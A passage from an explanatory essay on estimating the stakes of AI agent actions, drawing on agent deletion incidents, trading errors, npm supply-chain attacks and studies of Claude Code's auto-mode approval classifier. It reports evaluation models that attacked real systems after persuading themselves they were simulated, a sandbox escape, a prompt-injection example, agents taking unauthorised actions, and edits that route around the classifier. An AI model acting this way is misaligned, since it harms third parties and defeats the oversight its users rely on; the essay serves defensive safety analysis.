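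Both accounts describe an agent with wide access to a live system, so which one is right hardly affects the estimate of reach. Amazon itself says the access was wider than anyone intended. It adds that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. This is true of the stakes, since a role permits the same deletion whoever uses it. But the probability of error might be quite different, because an engineer with that role may be much less inclined to delete a working environment to fix it. Amazon says it has no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

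If Amazon's description is accurate, unexpectedly broad permissions led to only a small loss, an outage that few people noticed. An action's reach limits the possible loss, but the actual loss can be far smaller. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon described a later incident in similar terms, saying its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have".

### When the test environment isn't closed

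The PocketOS agent treated a live system as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes people making a similar mistake about an entire environment. Anthropic had asked Claude models to break into fictional targets and told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. In the most serious incident, models reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed anything.

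An attack on a fictional company inside a sealed environment has stakes of roughly zero, and a scorer who rated it that way would have been following the evidence. But the rating depends entirely on the seal. If $\pi$ is the probability that the environment has a way out, then

$$\text{average loss if wrong} = (1-\pi) \times L_{\text{closed}} + \pi \times L_{\text{open}}$$

Suppose a mistake would cost nothing in a closed environment and $1 million in an open one. Someone should estimate the expected loss at zero only if they are certain the environment is closed. If they are 99% sure, they should estimate it at $10,000.

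A false belief that an environment is closed can also make the loss larger. Anthropic ran these models without its usual classifiers and monitoring for preventing misuse, to measure what the models could do. It says this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. Containment therefore replaced several safeguards, and when it failed there was little else to limit the damage.

The models didn't reliably correct the mistake. Early in one run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. This was a good estimate of the stakes, but the model then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated, and went ahead. The action affected 15 real systems. A list of intended targets would have missed one of them, because it belonged to a security company that the model didn't know existed. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its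 target was real and carried on. The newest of the three stopped once it realised its target was real, although Anthropic warns against reading much into three separate incidents.

A capable enough agent can break out of even a correctly configured environment. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So $\pi$ depends on the agent as well as the environment, and an estimate made for last year's model may be too low for this year's. Anthropic lists two precautions that would have helped in its own case. Testing every route to the internet before a run lowers $\pi$, and watching the logs during the run lowers $L_{\text{open}}$ because someone can step in sooner.

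### The Rule of Two

It would be convenient to have a rule that needed no list of resources and no loss figures. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) comes close. It applies to attacks through planted instructions, known as prompt injection. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] It processes inputs that might be untrustworthy.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
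- [C] It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should have human approval or another reliable check on its actions. The rule builds on the "lethal trifecta", but its third property also covers changes that don't send any data out.

The reasoning is that the worst attacks need A, B and C together. For example, if an assistant can read a user's email and send replies, a spam message could contain instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, which removes A. It also does no real damage if the assistant works in a test account with no private data, which removes B, or if a person has to approve each message to a new recipient, which restricts C.

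The rule gives a coarse ranking of agents. An agent with all three properties is more exposed to a serious prompt injection than the same agent with any one removed. A developer can apply the rule from a description of the agent, before it makes any calls.

The rule can't rank two agents that both pass. Meta's examples include a research assistant that browses the web from a sandbox with no private data [AC], and a coding agent that runs code across a company's internal systems and can change some of those in production [BC]. Both have two properties, but a mistake by the second could do far more damage. The rule also can't distinguish between actions within a session, because the properties belong to the session as a whole, so the shop's 300 calls would all get the same result.

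Meta's rule would also have permitted agents much like the ones in the deletion cases. The PocketOS agent could access and change production, and neither side's account mentions planted instructions. If all its inputs were trusted, it had the same profile as Meta's coding agent. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and says developers still need to give each agent the least access its task requires.

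Clinton is less careful on this point. He writes that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, "the agent-specific risk is near zero". That may be fair for hijacking, but an agent that reads only the company's own code can still delete the company's database. His remedy for deletion is better. He suggests removing the delete action from the agent's tools. As he notes, an agent with a browser or a command line might find another way to delete things, so its credentials have to rule out deletion too. Even limiting PocketOS's domain token to Railway's project-level access wouldn't have ruled out deletion.

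## What do the money involved and the number of dependents show?

A list of everything an agent could alter doesn't show how much money is at stake, but some commands include the amount. If one of the shop's 300 calls is a refund, the call contains a figure in the same unit as the loss, and software can compare it with a limit in a fraction of a second. Most of what an agent changes has no such figure, so for a database or a piece of shared code, people often count how many other systems use it.

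### Approval thresholds and spending limits

An approval threshold requires a person to approve any single payment above a set amount. A spending limit caps the total an agent can spend over a period, such as a day. Companies have long applied both to their employees, and both are easy to apply to agents because nobody has to work out what a payment is for.

A sensible threshold is the amount at which a check pays for itself. Let $c$ be the cost of a check, $p$ the probability that a payment is wrong, $s$ the share of the amount that a wrong payment loses on average, and $d$ the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches. The break-even amount is

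$$A^* = \frac{c}{p \times s \times d}$$

Suppose a check costs 10 dollars, 1% of payments are wrong, half the amount of a wrong payment is lost, and the reviewer catches 80% of wrong payments. The threshold should then be 2,500 dollars, because checking smaller payments would cost more than it saves. The share lost, $s$, is the hardest figure to estimate, and it varies a lot between payments. A refund to a stranger's card may be impossible to recover, while a regular supplier who is paid twice will usually credit the extra payment.

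A threshold applies to one payment at a time, so splitting a payment avoids it. With a threshold of 2,500 dollars, an agent can make forty payments of 2,400 dollars and move 96,000 dollars without review. This can happen unintentionally if a supplier sends forty invoices, or if an agent that can't make one large payment tries several small ones.

A daily limit of 5,000 dollars would stop the agent after two of these payments, but someone has to decide whether the limit applies to each agent or to the whole shop. If the shop runs twenty agents with a limit of 5,000 dollars each, together they can pay out 100,000 dollars a day. A limit also blocks any payment that would exceed it, even an urgent one.

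### When the recorded amount is the mistake

Both controls assume that the recorded amount is right. Auditors face the same difficulty. An auditor who can't check every item in a company's accounts often samples in proportion to recorded value, so that each recorded dollar has the same chance of selection. With $n$ selections from a total recorded value of $V$, an item recorded at $v$ has roughly this chance of being in the sample, up to a maximum of 1:

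$$\frac{n \times v}{V}$$

Suppose a wholesaler's books show that customers owe it 10 million dollars, and the auditor makes 50 selections, one for every 200,000 dollars. A debt recorded at 200,000 dollars is certain to be in the sample, so the auditor will find out if the true figure is 2,000. But a debt recorded at 2,000 dollars that is really 200,000 has only a 1% chance of being selected, and an unrecorded debt has none. The method therefore suits an auditor who suspects the company of exaggerating what customers owe. To find understated or unrecorded debts, the auditor has to start from a different record, such as delivery notes, and check that each delivery appears in the books at the right amount.

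An approval threshold has the same weakness. If an agent enters 900 dollars for a contract that commits the shop to 90,000, the entry is below the threshold and nobody reviews it. Comparing the entry with the signed contract would reveal the mistake, because the contract's figure doesn't come from the agent.

Something similar happened at Citigroup's London brokerage in May 2022, although the order was far too large and only the figure that the trader checked was too small. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. One unit cost $7,684.40, so the system created an order worth about $444 billion across 349 stocks.

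The trader checked the size in a field that multiplies the number of units by the price. The price feed was down and the system used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

| What happened to the order | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Size limits stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
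| The trading system refused part of it, because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The rest reached a trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspended part of that during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended the remainder | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only 1.4 billion dollars' worth when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. Citigroup lost 48 million dollars.

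The size limits that worked applied to each stock separately, at 2 billion dollars or 200 million shares. An order for many stocks is divided by design, like a split payment, so a trader could have entered nearly 700 billion dollars across 349 stocks without breaking the 2-billion-dollar limit on any of them. The only limit on the total was a warning at 100 million dollars, which the trader could override. With no price feed, the warning showed only that the system couldn't find the total.

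It was also one of 711 warnings in a window that displayed 18 at a time. According to a parallel notice from the Bank of England, 65 of them were hard blocks, which nobody could override. The trader overrode the rest without scrolling through them. A final window showed the value of what remained, about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK".

Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the total from 2013, set at 4 billion dollars by the time of the error. The FCA concludes that a similar limit in London would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup introduced one there 11 days after the error and cut the limit for a single stock from 2 billion dollars to 250 million. As in the audit, a figure from a different record revealed the mistake. The trader discovered it with the help of a separate risk system, which showed the desk's position as hundreds of millions of dollars short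 instead of about a billion long.

The case also shows that the amount involved can be a poor guide to the loss. The 48 million dollar loss was about 3.4% of what Citigroup sold by mistake. Applying that percentage beforehand would have given an estimated loss of 2 million dollars for the intended trade and 15 billion for the order as entered. Neither estimate includes losses to other investors, who were trading while a broad European share index fell by just over 4%, or the fine of £27,766,200 that the FCA imposed.

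### A change with no price attached

Many costly actions have no amount to record. In August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of the trading in listed US shares, lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes because a technician had left one server out of a software update. The US securities regulator, the SEC, explains how this happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

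Knight's router was a program that took each customer order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the whole amount. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new scheme for retail investors, and Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight installed the code on the router's eight servers over several days from 27 July, but a technician missed one server and nobody reviewed the work.

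The scheme started on 1 August. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the switch still started Power Peg. This old function used to stop when an order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count and didn't retest Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. From 212 small retail orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

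No approval threshold based on money would have caught this change, because copying code to a server doesn't move any. The 212 orders were also small. A scoring system that treats a missing amount as zero will rank such a change lowest, so it should at least treat the amount as unknown.

Someone could still have roughly estimated the possible loss from the change by asking which payments or trades the router controlled, how much they could lose per minute, and how long it would take to stop them. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so if the losses had built up evenly, stopping the router after one minute would have limited them to about that amount.

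Knight had a limit that could have triggered such a stop. The unwanted shares went into an account with a 2 million dollar limit, which they would have exceeded in under a second at the average rate. But Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limit, so they had to know it already to tell that the position had exceeded it.

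The staff also made things worse by trying to undo the change. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg then started on those servers as well. An hour and a half before trading opened, an internal system had begun sending emails that named the error, 97 in all. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The rule that Knight broke requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits, either individually or over a short period, and to keep the firm's total exposure within a limit. The short-period and total limits address the splitting of a large order into smaller ones. They would also have caught Knight's orders whatever caused the fault, because they apply as orders leave the firm. An online shop can similarly set a hard limit on how much its payment account pays out per hour. This limits the loss when a change with no price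 attached causes wrong payments, but it doesn't stop a change from corrupting or exposing customer records.

### Counting dependents

For changes like these, the usual substitute for an amount is the number of dependents. Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They build on packages, pieces of code that others have published for reuse, and those packages use other packages in turn. In this small example, three packages use a shared one, and 100 applications use each of the three:

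```
                 ┌── A ── 100 applications
shared package ──┼── B ── 100 applications
                 └── C ── 100 applications
```

A, B and C are direct dependents of the shared package. The 300 applications are transitive dependents, because they rely on the package through A, B or C. The package has 303 dependents in all, but counting only the direct ones gives 3.

The total is correct only if no application uses more than one of A, B and C. If the same 100 applications used all three, there would be only 103 dependents, so the count has to be of distinct names rather than the sum of the branches. The search for dependents works like the search for an agent's reach, except that each step adds whatever uses the things already on the list.

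Open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse, has published measures of criticality. One is the *criticality score* from the Securing Critical Projects working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It rates projects from 0 (least critical) to 1, using ten inputs that each have a weight and a threshold.

| Input | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the project in commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) | 2 | 500,000 |
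| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 |
| Organisations that contributors belong to | 1 | 10 |
| Commits per week over the last year | 1 | 1,000 |
| Comments per issue over the last 90 days | 1 | 15 |
| Months since the project began | 1 | 120 |
| Months since the last update | −1 | 120 |
| Releases in the last year | 0.5 | 26 |
| Issues closed in the last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Issues updated in the last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |

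The programmer Rob Pike devised the formula:

$$C = \frac{1}{\sum_i \alpha_i} \sum_i \alpha_i \frac{\log(1+S_i)}{\log(1+\max(S_i, T_i))}$$

Here $S_i$ is the project's figure for an input, $\alpha_i$ is the weight and $T_i$ is the threshold above which any further increase does not raise the score. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, scores 0.99.

The tool's first input, labeled "dependents count", counts mentions in commit messages, which are only a rough sign of dependents. The working group calls this method "hack-ish" but chose it because it works even for programming languages that have no record of which packages depend on which.

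The other nine inputs mostly measure how busy a project is. Suppose one person at one organisation publishes a tiny package, never touches it again, and has no issues to deal with. Even with 500,000 mentions, the package would score only about 0.29. This is a serious weakness in a measure of stakes, because a small, finished package can have a huge number of dependents.

Plate (2022), in *Apples and apples?*, compared the score with Census II, a survey of the open-source packages in real companies' applications. Plate could score 1,342 of the survey's 1,833 packages. They averaged 0.45, with a low of 0.02. Fairly few were among the 200 highest-scoring projects in their programming language. The age of the surveyed applications may explain part of the difference. Plate also points out that a count of dependents can include only open-source ones, so it would miss a thousand banks that use a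 package in private software.

A system used inside a company may have no published count of its dependents. The shop's engineer could check the database's logs to see which programs have read from it in the last month. That would find the checkout and the mailing list, but probably not the program that prepares the annual tax return.

### Eleven lines and 2.6 billion downloads

In March 2016, a count of dependents would have given a much better warning than the size of the code. After a dispute over the name of one package, the programmer Azer Koçulu removed it and 272 others from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. One of them was left-pad, which was 11 lines long, according to *How one developer just broke Node, Babel and thousands of projects*, a news report from that day.

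npm recorded hundreds of failures a minute as projects that used left-pad, directly or through others, tried to download it. Another programmer published an identical replacement within ten minutes, but many of the failures continued. The replacement was version 1.0.0, and one package in the chain asked for exactly version 0.0.3. npm eventually restored the original from a backup, and the disruption ended after two and a half hours.

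A failed download stops a programmer from building a new version of a site, but it doesn't normally take down the version already running, so the harm was mostly lost working time. npm responded by announcing that it would make a package harder to remove if other packages needed it. In effect, this uses dependents to measure the stakes of one particular action, and it suits that action well because removing a package affects everyone who tries to download it.

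The count was much less informative in September 2025, when an attacker tricked a well-known developer into giving up control of his npm account. The attacker then published malicious versions of packages including chalk, which colours text on a programmer's screen, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* (2025) counts 18 packages with more than 2.6 billion downloads a week. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same packages repeatedly. When someone made a cryptocurrency payment on an affected website, the malicious code redirected the money to the attacker.

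An early count by the Security Alliance, a group of security researchers, put the theft at about 5 cents in one cryptocurrency and 20 dollars in another, according to The Defiant, a news site. Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) helps explain why so little was stolen. Wiz, a cloud security company, found in its own data that 99% of cloud environments already contained at least one of the packages. The malicious versions were available for only about two hours and reached at least 10% of environments. Even in those environments, the code could steal money only if a website sent it to a visitor's browser and the visitor then made a cryptocurrency payment.

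The stakes were higher than the 20 dollars stolen, because the same access could have delivered code that stole passwords from programmers' own computers. The founder of the Security Alliance called the attack a "generational fumble", meaning that the attacker had wasted a rare opportunity. Wiz thinks the main harm was the countless hours companies spent making sure they were safe, which no count of stolen money includes. The number of dependents was probably a fair guide to how much checking people had to do, but a very poor guide to how much they lost to theft.

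### What the count leaves out

A change harms a dependent only if the dependent receives it and then fails because of it. The average loss is therefore a sum over dependents:

$$\text{average loss if wrong} = \sum_i u_i \times b_i \times L_i$$

For dependent $i$, $u_i$ is the probability that it receives the faulty change before someone withdraws it, $b_i$ is the probability that the change then harms it, and $L_i$ is the size of the loss after allowing for any fallback. A plain count of dependents treats the product $u_i b_i L_i$ as the same for every dependent. The following invented figures show how much the results can differ.

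| Mistake | Dependents | $u$ | $b$ | $L$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a shared package | 303 | 1 | 0.9 | $200 | $54,540 |
| Releasing a faulty version and withdrawing it after two hours | 303 | 0.1 | 0.01 | $5,000 | $1,515 |
| Damaging a database that only the checkout uses | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

The first two mistakes affect the same package, but one costs 36 times as much as the other. The third costs the most, although the database has only one dependent.

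How tightly a dependent is coupled to the thing changed affects both $u$ and $b$, but whether tight coupling raises or lowers the stakes can't be known without knowing what kind of change is coming. Projects that asked for exactly version 0.0.3 of left-pad couldn't use the replacement. But a project that had fixed the exact version of every package it used would have been safe from the malicious release of chalk, because it would have kept using the old one.

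A package's purpose can also be misleading, because its code runs with the same access as the program that uses it. An ordinary bug in chalk would at worst give some text the wrong colour or crash a tool, which suggests that $L$ is small, but a malicious version can use the program's access for things unrelated to colouring text.

Dependents that update slowly are less exposed to a bad release, since it may be withdrawn before they install it, but they keep a security flaw for longer when the release is a fix. Update speed therefore has opposite effects on the stakes of acting and of not acting, and a count of dependents doesn't reflect this.

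A fallback reduces $L$. A company with its own copies of the packages it used could still build its software while left-pad was missing, and a shop with a second payment provider can switch to it within minutes. A dependent without an alternative has to wait, as many do during an outage at a shared infrastructure provider. Lists of dependents rarely include fallbacks, so someone usually has to ask about them, at least for the few dependents whose failure would do the most harm.

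The number of dependents also affects the probability of an attack. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links several compromises of popular packages to one group. The Stack quotes Amazon's security chief, who says that for attackers after money, compromising a few such packages is far more efficient than targeting organisations one at a time. Attackers who reason this way will choose packages with many dependents, so the changes with the widest reach are also more likely to be malicious. However, more people watch popular packages, which may be why the malicious versions of chalk and debug lasted only about two hours.

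## Can a language model judge the stakes from context?

Programmers use the command `make clean` to delete files that the computer can easily rebuild. A settings file inside the project determines which files it deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes this command. In one project it deletes a folder of rebuildable files, and in the other it deletes the source code and its full change history. Software can look up an amount of money, a permission or a count of dependents, but none of these would distinguish the two projects.

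### Why rules about names fall short

A rule based on the name of a tool or command has to treat both projects alike. If the rule allows the command, an agent will eventually destroy somebody's work, and if it doesn't, it will hold up routine work many times a day. The online shop has the same problem with folders. Deleting one called "temp" is harmless if the agent created it an hour ago, but could lose the shop money if the warehouse uses it to pass orders to the shop.

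Some commands reveal almost nothing about their stakes. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak's account of the approval system in the coding agent Cursor, mentions a command that runs a file called script.py. The command's safety depends entirely on what the file contains.

People who write security rules for agents usually want more than name rules can express. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write instructions for it in a file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that Claude Code's built-in permission patterns could enforce 16.6% of the security rules in such files, and human labels on a sample suggest the true share is lower. The patterns match commands, file paths or web addresses, so they can't enforce a rule like "never commit secrets", which depends on what the files contain.

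Name rules also tend to get broader over time. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as Python. Because a Python program can do nearly anything, such a rule in practice permits nearly any action.

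### A million scored tool calls

Alternatively, a language model can estimate the stakes from the request and its surrounding context. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Claude gave each call a risk score from 1, for an action with no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for one that could do substantial harm. Anthropic calls this "risk", but it is closer to a measure of stakes because it assumes that something goes wrong. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

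| Group of tool calls | Average score |
|---|---|
| Adding hidden leaks of access keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 |
| Checking that a system is running | 1.1 |

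The medical records example shows why the method is useful. Retrieving a record changes nothing and moves no money, so most simple indicators would rank its stakes near the bottom, but Claude scored them higher than those of a change to a live website.

The cryptocurrency trades look oddly low in the table, possibly because many of them weren't real. Anthropic can't tell whether anyone carried out the trades that Claude ordered. It also believes that many of the calls that leaked data were part of security tests. If so, the group at the top of the table may have had almost no stakes.

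Claude judged 0.8% of the calls in the sample, about 8,000, to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer.

Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score so that it could consider factors nobody had anticipated, but this means the scores are useful only for comparing actions with each other. A score of 6 doesn't mean twice the loss of a score of 3, and multiplying a score by the probability of error wouldn't give an expected loss.

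The averages can also hide the calls that matter most. A group with an average of 3.6 might consist of nine calls at 3 and one at 9. Anthropic left out groups with too few calls or customers, so an unusual and dangerous task might not appear at all. Because Anthropic saw each call in isolation, it couldn't compare the scores with the calls' actual consequences.

### How auto mode decides

Scoring past calls doesn't prevent harm. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model judges an action before it runs, instead of a person approving it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic describes three tiers.

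1. An action goes ahead at once if its tool can't change anything, as with reading or searching files, or if the user has written a narrow rule that allows it. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, which is a language model with instructions to allow or block. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

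The upper two tiers are also estimates of stakes, based on two simple signs: whether the tool can change anything and whether the change stays inside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives only a yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the filter allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

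The classifier's instructions are to judge what an action would really do, however harmless it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the script's contents. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including mass deletion of stored data, switching off logs and changes to live systems. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised this particular action, because serving the user's goal isn't enough.

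When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

The classifier doesn't receive the agent's own explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and found that including both made the classifier worse at catching overreach. But removing them also removes some useful facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

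Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and reasoned check | 0.4% | 17% |

The left column comes from 10,000 real tool calls in the work of Anthropic's employees. The right column comes from 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The full system missed about nine of those 52, and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

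The reasoned check removes about 810 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless calls but raises the miss rate by about ten percentage points. Whether it is worth using depends on the stakes. Suppose one call in 10,000 is overreaching and each false alarm costs a dollar in delay. The reasoned check then saves money as long as a missed action costs less than about $7,800 on average. It would be well worth using for the shop's text corrections, but for calls like the $2 million database migration, the shop would do better to accept the fast filter's false alarms. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

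### Danger and consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions.

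This is fairly encouraging for estimating stakes. The stakes estimate was right in these cases, but the classifier gave more weight to a weak sign of permission. Misreading consent mainly distorts the estimated probability of error, because an action that nobody asked for is more likely to be wrong.

However, the 52 actions were in the test because an employee had refused them or somebody had flagged them afterwards, so any danger that nobody noticed was left out. The test shows that the classifier is good at recognising dangers that people also recognise, but it can't show how well the classifier detects the ones they miss.

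Agents have the same trouble with consent when they choose their own actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as writing to the wrong record or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% across the other kinds of task. The unauthorised-action rate varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar shares of the tasks.

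An independent stress test gave Claude Code's auto mode deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions, according to OwnYourAI's *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a summary of the test. That figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* explains that auto mode allows file edits inside the project without sending them to the classifier, so the classifier never received 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. Agents could often use an edit to do what the classifier might have blocked as a command. Much of the failure therefore came from the simple rule that decides which actions the model judges.

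The same test suggests the classifier does respond to stakes. It blocked 9.2% of harmless actions in low-risk scenarios and 34.8% in high-risk ones. Greater caution is reasonable when a mistake would do more harm, but blocking a third of harmless actions would make the agent hard to use on the systems where people most want help.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment that compared auto mode with the human judgment it replaces. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Once in each session, the vendor running the study changed the text of an approval request to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

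The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the shop had required approval from both the classifier and a tester who clicked through most requests, it would have caught 943 of the dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier caught alone. Testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

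Fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so they missed most of them even when fresh.

But the experiment gives little evidence about the shop's engineer, who has picked ten calls out of 300 and means to read them properly. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests similar habits, although most of those requests are probably harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so people seem to look harder at one decision about a whole task than at many small ones. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, which favors a classifier with a list of dangerous things to look for. The experiment didn't test harm that depends on facts outside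 the text.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each on a scale from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Unlike the scale from the February study, this one had fixed points:

- 0: a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
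- 7: harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database.
- 10: irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included harm at 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

These are shares of flagged sessions, but comparing the two modes requires shares of all sessions. Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates, and the result reverses if the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. For example, if they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and four in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would appear in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 9.6 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions.

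The users weren't assigned to a mode at random either. Someone working on a live payment system may keep manual approval for that reason, and would also have more opportunities to do serious harm. A model graded the harm, and if it is similar to the classifier, it may well have rated as harmless some of the harmful actions the classifier allowed.

Anthropic sells the product, designed the comparison and published the result. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for this conflict of interest to explain, so the classifier is very probably better at spotting obvious danger than users who click out of habit. The evidence on real harm is weaker because no one followed the sessions to see which losses appeared weeks later. The grades measure how bad an action looked in the session record. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

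### Testing the ratings themselves

Auto mode only has to allow or block an action. Rating how much an action matters is harder, and an early independent test of this went badly. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) asked 15 people to record actions on a phone that they wouldn't want an AI agent to take unsupervised, such as changing account details or sending a message. Trained annotators then rated 209 of these recordings. They rated an action's impact as minimal if they would let an agent take it without asking, moderate if they would want to confirm it, and significant if they would insist on doing it themselves.

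Five models then rated the same actions, each with four kinds of prompt. A version of GPT-4 that could read screenshots did best, but it agreed with the annotators only 58.37% of the time. The annotators had rated 49.3% of the actions moderate, so a program that always answered "moderate" would have done better than 13 of the 20 combinations of model and prompt.

The models often overrated the stakes of trivial actions. GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's history as significant even though the history was empty. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models react to any deletion, whatever the circumstances, just as a rule based on an action's name would.

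These models are long out of date, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the problem with the labels still matters. Two annotators chose the same category for how reversible an action was only 55.5% of the time. When people disagree that much about the right answer, a low score may be due to the labels as much as the model.

A model can do much better when it is given a description of what might go wrong. *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents* (Lin and Milani Fard, 2025) reports results on R-Judge, a benchmark of 162 recorded agent runs. GPT-3.5 judged 54.9% of them correctly on its own and 75.3% with the benchmark's description of the risks. A description generated by GPT-4 worked nearly as well, at 73.5%. However, R-Judge only tests whether a model can tell safe runs from unsafe ones, as Owiredu-Ashley points out, so a correct answer doesn't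 show whether a mistake would cost 50 dollars or 2 million.

Any such test needs to report false alarms as well as misses. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven checks on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The Sentinel check missed about 5% of the risky cases but flagged 90% of the harmless ones, so it did little better than flagging everything. The paper's own method had the lowest false alarm rate, at 37%. On the shop's 300 calls, that would mean about 110 false alarms for an engineer with time for ten checks. Auto mode's rate of 0.4% would mean about one. Anthropic measured auto mode's rate on its employees' ordinary work, which is probably easier than a benchmark built to test defences. The real gap between the methods may therefore be smaller.

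### Judging effects instead of text

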